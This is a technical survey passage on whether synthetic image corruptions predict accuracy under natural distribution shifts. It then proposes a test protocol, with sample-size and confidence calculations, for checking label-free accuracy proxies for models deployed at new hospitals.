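Accuracy is easy to predict under some corruptions and hard under others, so the commonly used corruptions may be a poor selection. If a better selection behaved like real shifts, testers would have good reason to prefer it, since they can generate corruptions in any quantity, with known labels, causes and strengths. Shi, Torr and colleagues (2022), in *How Robust Is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?*, note that learning methods do well on some realistic datasets and badly on others for unknown reasons. But they add that success on a synthetic toy dataset is of little use if the method fails on a similar real problem.

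Most research on choosing corruptions is about model robustness, meaning how much accuracy a model keeps under a shift. A proxy's reliability is a different property, since a proxy can track a fragile model's 40-point drop perfectly or miss a robust model's 5-point drop. Robustness results therefore apply to proxies only by analogy. If models respond differently to corruptions and natural shifts, a proxy that works on corruptions may not work on natural shifts.

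### Robustness to corruptions and to natural shifts

Taori and colleagues ran 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. Models that are more accurate on ImageNet are usually more accurate on other images too, so the team measured robustness as the accuracy a model has beyond what its ImageNet accuracy predicts:

effective robustness of f = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)).

Here acc₁ is a model's accuracy on the ordinary test set, acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted one, and β(x) is the shifted accuracy typical of models with ordinary accuracy x. β comes from a straight line fitted to the accuracies of 78 models with standard training, after both accuracies were rescaled with the logit function, ln(a/(1 − a)). If models with 76% accuracy on ImageNet typically reach 64% on new photographs, a model with the same ImageNet accuracy that reaches 66% has an effective robustness of 2 points.

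Three of their networks have almost the same ImageNet accuracy but differ in training (all figures are percentages or percentage points):

| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Average accuracy on corruptions | Effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard training | 76.1 | 41.6 | −0.8 |
| ResNet-50, trained with DeepAugment and AugMix | 75.8 | 58.3 | −0.1 |
| ResNet-152, trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes | 76.2 | 47.3 | 2.1 |

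Training on altered images raised accuracy on corruptions by almost 17 points, but it raised effective robustness on the re-collected photographs by only 0.7 points. With a test set of 10,000 images, that smaller gain could be chance. The network trained on more classes gained much less on corruptions but more on the photographs.

The next table gives the correlation between effective robustness on synthetic and natural shifts across the models with special training or extra data. In the "Neighbouring frames" test, a model must be right on a video frame and on all similar frames close to it.

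| Synthetic test | ImageNet-V2 | ObjectNet | Video frames | Neighbouring frames | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all corruptions | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.02 |
| Brightness, from ImageNet-C's JPEG files | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Brightness, applied directly | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| Gaussian noise, applied directly | −0.01 | −0.13 | 0.41 | 0.68 | −0.04 |
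| Fog, applied directly | 0.14 | 0.07 | −0.04 | −0.59 | 0.02 |

The average over all corruptions is somewhat predictive for video frames but tells us almost nothing about ObjectNet or ImageNet-A. Some single corruptions predict better than the average, but none predicts well for every natural shift. A tester using only ImageNet-V2 to select corruptions would choose brightness and drop Gaussian noise, although noise is much more predictive for neighbouring frames. The file format also seems to matter, since brightness is less predictive when the images have not been JPEG-compressed.

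A high correlation also does not mean that the corruption resembles the natural shift. A ResNet-50 trained on brightened images had an effective robustness of −0.3 on ImageNet-V2, against −0.4 for a comparable network trained without them. The correlation itself depends on which models are included. For ImageNet's artistic renditions, the correlation with average corruption robustness was 0.35 over all the specially trained models, but 0.76 when Taori and colleagues left out the models trained on extra data or on adversarial examples.

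### Choosing corruptions that do not repeat each other

The average over ImageNet-C may be a weak guide because many of its corruptions are alike. Noise and blur both damage fine detail, for example, so a benchmark with several of each measures much the same weakness repeatedly. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, looked for a set of corruptions with less overlap.

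They measured how far two corruptions overlap by training one copy of a network on clean images and one copy on each corruption. For noise and blur,

overlap = ½ · (gain on blur from noise training / gain on blur from blur training + gain on noise from blur training / gain on noise from noise training).

A gain is the increase in the share of clean accuracy that the network keeps. Negative overlaps count as zero. Suppose the network trained on clean images keeps 60% of its accuracy under blur and 50% under noise. Training on blur raises these shares to 90% and 60%, and training on noise raises them to 75% and 90%. The overlap is ½ · (15/30 + 10/40), or about 0.38.

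Laugros and colleagues calculated this for every pair of 40 corruptions and grouped corruptions with similar patterns of overlap. Five of the six resulting categories have an obvious theme: spatial changes, blur, lighting, fine-grained artefacts and colour. The sixth is a mixture. As a check, they measured how much accuracy 21 other models lost under each corruption. The losses from two corruptions had an average correlation of 0.67 when both were in the same category and 0.10 when they were in different categories.

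They then drew 1,000 random benchmarks of each design and correlated the models' losses on these benchmarks with their losses on five natural versions of ImageNet.

| Categories | Corruptions per category | Total corruptions | Average correlation with natural shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 0.668 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 0.694 |
| 6 | 1 | 6 | 0.716 |
| 4 | 3 | 12 | 0.720 |
| 6 | 2 | 12 | 0.740 |
| 6 | 3 | 18 | 0.748 |

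Covering more categories helped at the same total size. Adding corruptions to every category and keeping the categories balanced also helped. When some categories dominated the benchmarks with 12 corruptions, the correlation fell from 0.740 to as low as 0.680.

ImageNet-C had a correlation of 0.702, about 0.05 lower than the best design. Most of the gain came from artistic renditions (0.565 to 0.707), sketches and ImageNet-A. On ImageNet-V2 the correlation fell from 0.857 to 0.785, and Laugros and colleagues do not know why. With 21 models, a correlation of 0.70 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.38 to 0.87. The difference between the benchmarks is less uncertain than either value because both were tested on the same models, but 21 models is still a small pool for establishing a gain of about 0.05.

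These correlations are far higher than Taori and colleagues' 0.25 for ImageNet-V2, probably in part because the two teams measured different things. Laugros and colleagues used the plain drop in accuracy, without subtracting what ordinary accuracy predicts. They state that their models' ordinary accuracies are comparable, but the models range from a small ResNet-18 to a large ResNeXt-101 pretrained on extra data. Some of the correlation may arise because better models lose less accuracy on every kind of image.

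### The same question on many tasks

All five natural shifts in that study are versions of ImageNet. Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022) studied similar questions in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, using 36 datasets from ten tasks, including Camelyon17, FMoW and wildlife camera images. They fine-tuned more than 31,000 networks of nine architectures and tested them on 172 pairs of source and target datasets. They also applied 17 corruption types at five severities to the source test images.

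This design directly tests whether corruptions can help rank models for a new site, because measuring accuracy on corrupted source images requires no target labels. That accuracy correlated with target accuracy, but less strongly than accuracy on the uncorrupted source images did. Wenzel and colleagues then fitted a line from source accuracy to target accuracy and found that corruptions did very little to help predict deviations from it.

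Accuracy on other natural datasets for the same task was the best predictor, and it added substantial information beyond source accuracy. For networks trained on PACS sketches and tested on PACS photographs, for example, this predictor is their average accuracy on the paintings and cartoons. Wenzel and colleagues conclude that corruptions should not replace real shifted data.

Calibration was a partial exception. A network's calibration error on corrupted images predicted its calibration error on natural shifts clearly better than its calibration error on clean images did. This matters for average confidence, which relies on calibration. A hospital with no labelled shifted data could learn something from corruptions about how far to trust its model's confidence, although other natural datasets were again the better guide.

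Many relationships held only for some tasks. Target accuracy rose steadily with source accuracy on some pairs of datasets. On others, models with nearly equal source accuracy had very different target accuracy, or all models failed, or there was no visible pattern. Calibration had a strong positive correlation with target accuracy on wildlife cameras and a strong negative one on FMoW. Corruptions were more informative about networks trained on artificial images, such as clip art, and tested on real ones than about the reverse. The corruptions that Laugros and colleagues selected, which work well for ImageNet, may therefore not work for tissue slides.

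Wenzel and colleagues suggest that generative models could produce more useful synthetic shifts. In CIFAR-10-Warehouse, proxies estimated accuracy less well on generated images than on ordinary photographs found through search, but this does not necessarily make the generated images a more realistic test.

### Corruptions unlike those in ImageNet-C

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, point out that a benchmark with 15 corruption types is a very small sample of possible corruptions. Leaving the test corruptions out of the training data does not prevent overfitting to them. In one of their experiments, networks trained on overlaid, slightly shifted copies of images did well on motion blur without being trained on it, because such copies look blurred.

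To find dissimilar corruptions, they describe each corruption t by the average change it causes in a network's features:

f(t) = average over images x of [features of t(x) − features of x].

Two corruptions are similar if these averages lie close together. Mintun and colleagues wrote 30 new corruptions and kept the ten farthest from ImageNet-C. They set the severities so that both benchmarks were equally hard for a network with standard training. The table gives ResNet-50's error rates in per cent.

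| Training | ImageNet-C | New corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1 | 57.7 |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 |
| Patch Gaussian (noise in square patches) | 49.3 | 56.6 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 |

Patch Gaussian and AugMix look equally good on ImageNet-C, but Patch Gaussian loses nearly all of its advantage on the new corruptions. The result also depends on which of the ten new corruptions are included. Without two of them, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would be almost no better than standard training.

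Researchers who fit a proxy on some corruptions and test it on similar ones risk the same mistake. Splitting the corruptions by feature distance would be stricter than using Guillory and colleagues' two groups, which both contain noise, but it would still test the proxy only on corruptions.

Mintun and colleagues also propose looking for corruptions that resemble real shifts as closely as possible, because they hypothesize that robustness carries over between changes that look alike. They did not test this on real data. Their measure compares each altered image with its own original, and images from a new hospital don't come in such pairs.

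### Real photographs of labelled pictures

ImageNet-ES pairs labelled ImageNet pictures with photographs of them taken under different lighting and camera settings. To build it, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, displayed 2,000 pictures on a screen in a dark room and photographed them with the ceiling lamps on or off. They varied the camera's sensitivity, shutter speed and aperture, which produced 202,000 photographs. The dataset keeps the main advantages of synthetic corruptions, because the labels carry over and the cause of each change is known, but its blur and noise come from a real camera.

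Results on corrupted images poorly predicted which training would help on these photographs. The table gives the accuracy of a fine-tuned ResNet-50 in per cent.

| Fine-tuning | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-ES |
|---|---|---|
| Cropping, resizing and flipping | 51.0 | 49.6 |
| Also simple colour changes | 51.7 | 50.4 |
| Also DeepAugment and AugMix | 57.4 | 49.1 |
| Cropping, resizing and flipping, with ImageNet-ES photographs | 51.8 | 55.8 |

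Adding DeepAugment and AugMix raised accuracy by 5.7 points on ImageNet-C but lowered it by 1.3 points on the photographs. In a separate comparison, a ResNet-50 trained with both methods was 11 points more accurate on the photographs than an ordinary one, but the first model had also been pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet.

The severity of a real change can be hard to judge by eye. An ordinary ResNet-50 was only 32% accurate on photos taken with the camera's automatic exposure, which is designed to produce pictures that people like, but averaged 50% over all the manual settings.

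Baek, Park and colleagues came close to testing a proxy when they averaged several scores over 1,000 photographs for each of 54 combinations of light and camera settings. An EfficientNet's confidence generally rose with its accuracy. In contrast, scores from ViM, a newer method for detecting unfamiliar images, indicated that many photographs were familiar under settings where the network got almost everything wrong. Average confidence can thus follow accuracy under real changes in how an image is recorded, as well as programmed ones. But the test covers one network on many versions of the same pictures, and accuracy varied widely between settings (from about 5% to 79% for a ResNet-50), which makes a high correlation easy to reach.

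Photographing a screen leaves out the way light falls on real objects. *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025) introduced *ImageNet-ES Diverse*, which partly addresses this. The dataset uses printed pictures under six kinds of lighting, according to *Measurement Plasticity* (2025). Subjects and class frequencies stay fixed in both this dataset and the screen-based one, so neither can reproduce the shift to a hospital with different patients.

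### Corruptions for models trained on the web

ImageNet-C is also a problematic test for recent models because those trained on billions of web images have already seen most of its corruptions. The web contains many noisy, blurred and heavily compressed pictures. For *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) designed six distortions that rarely occur online. Some rebuild the picture as a mosaic of other pictures or cut it into bent vertical strips, and others cover it with stickers or geometric shapes. The Fréchet distance from LAION, a huge collection of web images, is about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C.

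The distorted images are hard to classify but still contain usable information. Fine-tuning a large vision transformer on them raised its accuracy from 51% to 94% on vertical strips and from 25% to 67% on stickers.

For recent models, LAION-C is therefore a better test of whether a proxy copes with unfamiliar images. But its distortions are unfamiliar because they hardly ever occur, so it is not necessarily a better substitute for a natural shift. High correlations on LAION-C would also need careful interpretation, because accuracies on it vary so widely. Across nine models and all distortion strengths, they had a standard deviation of about 27 points, compared with about 10 on other common benchmarks. By the formula for noisy proxies given earlier, a proxy with random errors of 10 points would have a correlation with accuracy of 0.94 on LAION-C and 0.71 on the other benchmarks.

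### Resampling natural images

A tester can also control a shift without altering any image. Shi and colleagues did this with Camelyon17 and FMoW by selecting training images so that the label depends on where an image came from, while leaving the target images as they were. In the simplest case, with two hospitals and equal numbers of tumour and normal patches, a correlation of 0 means that half of each hospital's patches show tumour. At 0.5, tumour appears in 75% of one hospital's patches and 25% of the other's. At 1, all tumour patches come from the first hospital and all normal patches from the second. A network can then use the first hospital's stain as a shortcut for recognising tumours.

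The next table gives target accuracy in per cent for networks with ordinary supervised training. Shi and colleagues retrained the last layer on a tenth of the labelled target data before measuring accuracy. The "as trained" columns subtract the accuracy gained from this retraining, because a hospital without labels could not do it.

| Training data | Camelyon17, retrained | Camelyon17, as trained | FMoW worst region, retrained | FMoW worst region, as trained |
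|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.8 | 79.4 | 35.6 | 28.7 |
| Correlation 0.5 | 81.5 | 78.1 | 32.3 | 26.3 |
| Correlation 1 | 73.4 | 67.5 | 25.7 | 20.4 |

Shi and colleagues measured accuracy and did not test proxies, but their design is well suited to studying why proxies fail on subgroups. It tests every network on the same target images and lets the tester set how strongly the shortcut correlates with the label. This can isolate the effect of shortcuts, which Yu and colleagues' comparison with PACS could not do. If shortcuts cause the confident mistakes that proxies miss, a confidence-based proxy should overestimate accuracy by more as the correlation rises.

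Resampling has side effects that such a test would have to control. Selecting images leaves fewer for training, which can lower source accuracy too. On FMoW, the gap between source accuracy and retrained target accuracy shrank from 37.7 points on the original data to 12.3 at a correlation of 1, because source accuracy fell more than target accuracy. Using the same number of training images in every version would avoid part of this problem. Each version also needs several training runs, since retrained accuracy on Camelyon17 at a correlation of 1 had a standard deviation of about 6 points between runs.

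The method can vary only what a dataset records, such as the hospital, region or year. It cannot add a scanner that is missing from the dataset, and the Camelyon17 test patches still come from the same ten slides.

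## A test suite that would establish a proxy's reliability

A hospital that wants to rely on a proxy needs to know how often the proxy fails at similar hospitals, and existing tests provide little evidence about this. Researchers have already tried most parts of a better test, often in related fields, but none of the main studies of proxies combines them. The protocol below, including the limits and sample sizes in its examples, is therefore a proposal.

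### The claim

Testers should write down the claim before they run anything. It should name the use, the deployments and the largest tolerable error.

| Use | Example of a claim about a new hospital | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating accuracy | The estimate is within 5 points of the true accuracy | A larger error |
| Ranking models | The proxy's favourite is at most 2 points less accurate than the best model | A larger loss |
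| Raising an alarm | Any drop of more than 5 points triggers an alarm | A missed drop (false alarms need their own limit) |

The claim that a proxy is reliable at "new hospitals" is too broad to test. A testable claim might cover networks that detect pneumonia in adult chest X-rays at European hospitals that follow the same labelling rules as the source. A clinic that worries about missed melanomas should make the claim about sensitivity, because a proxy can estimate overall accuracy well but sensitivity badly.

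Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues (2025), in *Suitability Filter*, define an alarm this precisely. The user first sets a margin, which is the largest acceptable drop in accuracy. The filter then works as follows:

1. On labelled source images, fit a regression that predicts whether the model is right about an image. Its inputs are twelve numbers computed from the model's output, such as confidence and entropy.
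2. Average the predicted probabilities over a labelled test set from the source and over the user's unlabelled images.
3. Start from the assumption that accuracy has fallen by more than the margin, and run a statistical test of it. If the data reject the assumption, the output is "suitable". Otherwise it is "inconclusive".

The user needs evidence that the model still works, not just a lack of evidence that it has failed. The usual 5% limit on wrong approvals holds only if the user knows how far off the predicted probabilities are on the target data, which requires target labels.

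### Shifts grouped by cause

The suite should group test shifts by cause, such as a new scanner, different patients, a later year or new labelling rules. An average over all shifts can hide a cause for which the proxy fails. In the chest X-ray tests of *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026), changes in patient demographics affected performance less than scanner changes did, but their effects varied more and were harder to predict.

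Each cause also needs several datasets. CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2 are both attempts to re-collect CIFAR-10, yet they lead to opposite conclusions about some methods. The table shows the errors, in points, that *ALSA* reports for two older proxies and two versions of its own method.

| Method | CIFAR-10.1 | CIFAR-10.2 |
|---|---|---|
| ATC | 1.27 | 4.59 |
| COT | 3.02 | 6.20 |
| ALSA-G | 1.22 | 4.19 |
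| ALSA-E | 2.83 | 0.61 |

With CIFAR-10.1 alone, a tester would prefer ATC to ALSA-E. With CIFAR-10.2 alone, the same tester would strongly prefer ALSA-E.

The suite should include harmless shifts too, so that a proxy cannot pass by raising an alarm at every unfamiliar image.

A proxy can face new hospitals with a familiar kind of change or a kind of change that nobody used to fit it. Testing both takes four steps:

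1. Sort the labelled datasets by cause and, within each cause, by hospital, site or year.
2. Fit the proxy on all hospitals but one, test it on the remaining one, and repeat this for every hospital.
3. Remove a whole cause from the fitting data, for example every change of scanner, and test on that cause. A hospital with both a new scanner and different patients belongs to both groups, so it must stay out of the fitting data when either cause is under test.
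4. Freeze the proxy, including its sign, thresholds and regression, and run it once on hospitals that nobody has used before.

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) describes the same procedure as step 2, but for choosing the settings of models trained for new domains. The paper notes that this procedure assumes the training and test domains come from one larger distribution of domains. Step 3 relaxes this assumption somewhat, because the proxy is tested on a cause that is missing from the fitting data. Guillory and colleagues similarly fitted on corruptions and tested on natural shifts, but they did not hold out individual natural causes.

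Step 4 matters because many methods leave choices open. MOVAL, for example, averages three estimates, and Li and colleagues used different combinations for different tasks and metrics. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete. For MOVAL, a suite would require a fixed rule that picks the combination from source data, so that a user with a new task could follow it.

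### The pool of models

A proxy that works for one family of networks may fail for another, so the pool of networks should vary in architecture, training method, pretraining and random seed. In ODP-Bench, Yu and colleagues compared three kinds of pretraining on PACS. ATC, neighbourhood invariance and COTT ranked models best after pretraining with CLIP, less well after MoCo, which learns from images without labels, and worst after ordinary pretraining on labelled ImageNet photographs. Agreement between models worked best with ordinary pretraining. A pool with only one kind of pretraining would favour some proxies over others. Most proxies, though not ATC, also ranked vision transformers less well than 50-layer ResNets.

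ODP-Bench's model pools for Camelyon17, FMoW, iWildCam and RxRx1 each cover 30 architectures, but every network started from ImageNet weights learned with labels. A stricter suite would add other starting points and training methods. It would also hold out whole model families, for example by fitting a regression on ResNets and testing it on transformers.

Testers should publish the models' true accuracies next to every rank correlation, because a wider spread in accuracy raises the correlation. They should also report rankings within each model family, since a hospital may have to choose between two versions of the same network.

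### Leakage

Information about the test data can reach the models through pretraining. To look for this, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, adapted a pretrained ResNet-50 by training either the whole network or only its last layer, which keeps the pretrained features. The table gives accuracy on test domains in per cent.

| Pretraining and test data | Last layer only | Whole network |
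|---|---|---|
| Labelled ImageNet, OfficeHome | 67.9 | 65.5 |
| Labelled ImageNet, sketches in PACS | 45.9 | 77.1 |
| MoCo-v2 (no labels), OfficeHome | 43.4 | 57.3 |

On OfficeHome, networks did better when they learned less from the training domains. This advantage disappeared when pretraining used no labels, and it did not occur on sketches, which don't look like ImageNet images. The team concludes that labelled pretraining leaks information about test domains that resemble ImageNet.

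These experiments measured accuracy and did not test proxies. But a model that has already learned from similar images faces a milder shift than its training set suggests, which probably makes the proxy's task easier too. Testers could search the pretraining data for near-duplicates of the test images and repeat the test with models that had different pretraining. They should still include pretrained models, because most users will deploy them.

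Test data can also leak through a second model that some proxies use. FRAP, Li and colleagues' method, uses CLIP or SigLIP and could look good because that foundation model was trained on the test images with their captions. The leakage check would then have to cover the foundation model's training data, which may not be public.

Training on altered images can also build the test shift into the training data. For this reason, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz rule out training on rotated images for one of their datasets, which consists of handwritten digits at different angles. They also used different digit images for each angle, because they regard sharing images between training and test domains as a leak. A suite should apply both rules to proxies. If the fitting shifts and test shifts are altered copies of the same photographs, a regression can benefit from peculiarities of those photographs.

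Researchers can also leak information by choosing settings that happen to suit the test data. Yu, Zhang and colleagues measured how much accuracy models gained from settings chosen with test labels. On the autumn, rock and dim-light images of NICO++, the average gain was 0.49 points when each domain had its own settings and 0.10 points when all three shared settings. Over four such groups of three domains, sharing settings reduced the gain by 35% to 79%. Testing one frozen proxy on many hospitals should limit this leak in the same way.

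### Baselines, and what a proxy is worth in labels

Three simple methods belong in every comparison: source accuracy, average confidence and a small random sample of labelled target images.

Simple baselines can be surprisingly strong when implemented carefully. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained networks in the ordinary way, with a modern architecture and altered training images, and beat the best published results of specialised methods on four datasets. On OfficeHome, ordinary training reached 67.5%, compared with 65.5% for the best earlier method. Pouget and colleagues didn't compare their filter with any other method because they considered the problem new, but they could have compared it with an alarm based on a few labelled images.

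A proxy's error has an equivalent in labels. If the true accuracy is p and someone labels n random images, the share of correct predictions in the sample differs from p by an average of about

√(2/π) · √(p(1 − p)/n).

Setting this equal to the proxy's MAE, written E as a fraction, gives

n = 2p(1 − p) / (πE²).

At 70% accuracy and an MAE of 5 points, n is 0.42 / (π · 0.0025), or about 54 labels. The table gives other values.

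| Proxy's MAE | Labels at 50% accuracy | At 70% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 16 | 14 | 6 |
| 5 points | 64 | 54 | 23 |
| 2 points | 398 | 335 | 144 |
| 1 point | 1,592 | 1,337 | 573 |

Assuming 70% accuracy throughout, the errors that Baek and colleagues measured imply that ALine-D's estimates on FMoW were about as accurate as those from labelling 790 random examples. On Camelyon17, ALine-D's estimates were only as accurate as those from labelling 45, and ATC's were about as accurate as those a pathologist would get by labelling ten random patches from the new hospital.

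The conversion assumes independent labels from a random sample. Five scans of the same patient provide less information than scans of five patients. If the correctness of the model's answers has a correlation of 0.2 within patients, a sample with five scans per patient would need about 97 labels instead of 54. Estimates with an MAE of 5 points can also be off by much more than 5 points, since the 95% interval with 54 labels is about 12 points either side.

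The conversion leaves out another advantage of labels. An accuracy estimate from a random labelled sample is unbiased, and its error shrinks as the sample grows. A proxy, however, may overestimate accuracy at every hospital with a certain scanner, and adding more unlabelled scans will not correct this.

The number of labels needed to rank two models depends on how often only one of them is right. If that happens on 12% of the images and their accuracies are 3 points apart, about 94 labels would identify the better model 80% of the time, and 218 would do so 90% of the time.

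### What to report

For each hospital, testers should report the signed error, which shows whether the proxy overestimated accuracy, and the rank correlation. They should add the accuracy lost by trusting the ranking:

loss = accuracy of the best model − accuracy of the proxy's favourite.

The same calculation for the model with the highest source accuracy shows whether the proxy improved the choice. If that model and the one the proxy ranks first are both 1 point worse than the best model, the proxy added nothing, however high its correlation.

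A test suite should report a proxy's worst result across hospitals as well as its average. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) makes a similar argument about 24 measures meant to predict a network's generalization error, the gap between its error on training data and on new data from the same distribution. An earlier study had averaged the results over many experimental settings, but the paper argues that a theory should be judged by its worst prediction.

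Their test compares two settings that differ in one respect, such as a depth of two layers against three. They trained ten networks with each setting and checked all 100 pairs made up of one network from each. The sign-error is the share of pairs that a measure puts in the wrong order, so 0 is perfect and a coin flip gives 0.5. Across 1.6 million such comparisons, some measures had low average errors, but each of the 24 had a sign-error of 1 for at least one pair of settings, meaning that it put every pair of networks in the wrong order.

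Dziugaite and colleagues then split the comparisons by the setting that changed. Most measures worked well when training set size changed, but none was robust to changes in network width or depth. A suite for proxies could likewise split its results by the cause of the shift, and report a proxy's worst hospital for scanner changes separately from its worst hospital for patient changes.

But a worst case can be due to chance alone. If two models differ by half a point at a hospital with 500 labelled scans, even a perfect proxy will often seem to rank them wrongly. Dziugaite and colleagues discarded comparisons in which the difference was within the noise, which left only 328 of 4,000 comparisons for changes in width. The worst case also tends to look worse as the number of hospitals grows, so testers should state that number and add a less extreme figure, such as the 90th percentile that Dziugaite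 and colleagues use.

Every average needs a confidence interval. The US Food and Drug Administration already requires them in submissions for AI-enabled medical devices, according to *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026). But an interval based on images describes only the hospitals in the test. To get an interval for hospitals in general, a tester can draw whole hospitals at random with replacement, recompute the average each time and report the range of results.

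Suppose a proxy's errors at ten hospitals are 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5 and 17 points, with 1,000 labelled scans from each. The average error is 4 points. Its standard error would be about 0.5 points if only the choice of scans varied, but it rises to 1.5 points because the errors vary far more between hospitals. Even this figure is unreliable, since about 35% of random draws of ten hospitals from this set, with replacement, would leave out the one with the 17-point error.

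### How many hospitals

Suppose a proxy fails at an unknown share q of all hospitals covered by the claim. The chance of seeing no failure at k independent hospitals is (1 − q)^k. Values of q for which this chance is below 5% are hard to reconcile with a clean record, which leaves an upper bound of

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/k).

| Independent hospitals | 95% upper bound with no failures | With one failure |
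|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 66% |
| 10 | 26% | 39% |
| 20 | 14% | 22% |
| 59 | 5% | 8% |

If a proxy succeeded at all ten test hospitals, the 95% confidence upper bound on its failure rate at other hospitals would still be about 26%. Camelyon17 has a single test hospital, and the bound after one success is 95%. Even if the three hospital shifts in *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* all counted as independent successes, the bound would be 63%.

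Running more experiments does not help if they reuse the same domains. Pouget and colleagues ran nearly 29,000 experiments on FMoW, and the filter never approved the model in the roughly 8,400 where accuracy fell by more than 3 points. These cases are not independent, because all the experiments come from 46 portions of one satellite dataset and three networks that differ only in their random seed. If the 8,400 cases were independent, the upper bound on the rate of wrong approvals would be 0.04%. With 46 independent successes it would be 6.3%, and only some of the 46 portions involved a harmful drop.

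The choice of target also affects how many hospitals a suite needs. If 19 past hospitals and a new one are interchangeable, the new one has a 5% chance of having the largest error of the twenty, so its error will be no larger than the largest past error 95% of the time, averaged over possible sets of hospitals. A suite needs 59 hospitals to give 95% confidence that at least 95% of all hospitals have errors no larger than the largest one in the suite. *Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios* (2024) develops related methods for data grouped by environment. In its experiments, leaving out one environment at a time tended to give smaller prediction sets when there were few environments, while splitting the environments into two groups worked better when there were many.

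These figures assume, most importantly, that future deployments will resemble the sampled hospitals. Hospitals that share labelled scans may be larger and better equipped than average, and both scanners and networks will change after the test. The figures also assume that the hospitals are independent, which is doubtful if several belong to one chain that bought the same machines. Testers must define a failure in advance and measure accuracy precisely enough to recognise one.

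The bound also assumes that the proxy was chosen beforehand. If ten proxies each fail at 30% of hospitals, independently of one another, the chance that at least one has no failures at ten hospitals is 25%. A paper that reported only that proxy would give an upper bound of 26%, which is below the true failure rate.

### Costly labels and wrong labels

A suite with 500 labelled scans from each of 59 hospitals would need 29,500 labels for a single cause. If the resulting proxy had an MAE of 5 points at 70% accuracy, each use would save about 54 labels, so it would take roughly 550 uses to save as many labels as the suite required. A hospital that wants to check one classifier once would do better to label some scans. The suite makes more sense for a manufacturer that monitors hundreds of hospitals every month, or where existing records contain the labels.

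Generated images could reduce the cost a little by helping testers decide which hospitals' data to label first. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* changes the scanner or the patient's recorded sex in existing chest X-rays. The resulting performance changes had a correlation of 0.93 with those on real shifted data, against 0.30 for the best ordinary corruption. Kendall's τ, which compares only the order, was 0.49 against 0.13. But these results concern model performance, not proxies, and obtaining them required real labelled data.

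Natural labels are also noisy. *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (2026) compares several sets of labels for the same 650 X-rays. For pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), one reader put 122 images in the highest of three categories and another put 114. After the conflicts were settled, the number was 136. Two people working from the written reports put 92 and 93 in that category.

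Labels can also be less accurate than their makers believe. *Can we trust deep learning models diagnosis?* (2019) compares four chest X-ray collections. It cites estimates of label accuracy 10–30% below the original figures and names the label extraction method as a possible cause of the shift between collections.

Wrong labels can make a correct accuracy estimate look wrong. Suppose a two-class model is right on 90% of images and 5% of the labels are wrong at random. The measured accuracy is then 0.9 · 0.95 + 0.1 · 0.05 = 86%, so a proxy that correctly estimated 90% would seem to be off by 4 points. Random errors shrink the differences between models but do not change their order, so they affect rankings less. Systematic errors can change the order, for example if some models have learned the same mistakes as the software that extracted the labels. Several experts should therefore label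 at least part of each test set independently, and the suite should include their rate of disagreement.

### Shifts outside the suite

No finite suite can cover every shift, and unlabelled data alone cannot determine accuracy under all of them, so it is best to keep any claim of reliability narrow. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) finds that the best methods for dealing with shortcuts on one benchmark often do badly on another, and recommends choosing a method with the benchmark most similar to one's own problem. A hospital could likewise use the results for its own kind of shift instead of the overall average. Datasets that let testers vary one cause at a time, such as resampled versions of Camelyon17, can help show where a claim stops holding.

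For methods based on agreement, a user can also check whether the agreement rates lie on a line before trusting an estimate. A suite should specify in advance the cut-off for an acceptable fit. Baek and colleagues call a fit strong if R² is at least 0.95 and weak if it is at most 0.75, but they chose these values only to describe the eight shifts they studied.

Passing the check does not guarantee a good estimate. On CIFAR-10.2, R² was 0.996 for agreement and 0.999 for accuracy, but the slopes of the two lines differed (0.839 against 0.768). ALine-D's average error was 3.9 points there, compared with 1.1 on CIFAR-10.1. The check also cannot detect a change in labelling rules, because such a change does not affect the models' predictions.

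### Labelled audits

Periodic labelling covers some of what the suite and the check miss. Pouget and colleagues suggest that a model's owner regularly collect a small labelled sample from a user and correct the alarm with it:

new margin = margin + overestimate on the source − overestimate on the user's data.

If the margin is 5 points and the filter overestimates accuracy by 1 point on the source and 4 points on the user's data, the corrected margin is 2. The filter then approves the model only if the estimated drop is at most 2 points, which corresponds to a true drop of at most 5. Pouget and colleagues did not apply this correction in their main experiments. They point out that labels from the user may be unavailable, and that a small sample may not represent the deployment.

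An audit can also raise an alarm without any proxy. Suppose a classifier should be right on 90% of scans, and every month the hospital labels 100 scans chosen at random. If the hospital raises an alarm at 16 or more mistakes, the chance of a false alarm is 4% each month, and the chance of detecting a fall to 80% accuracy is 87%. Over a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is 39%. Raising the threshold to 18 mistakes lowers that to 11%, but the chance of detecting the fall is then 73% in the first month and 93% within two months.

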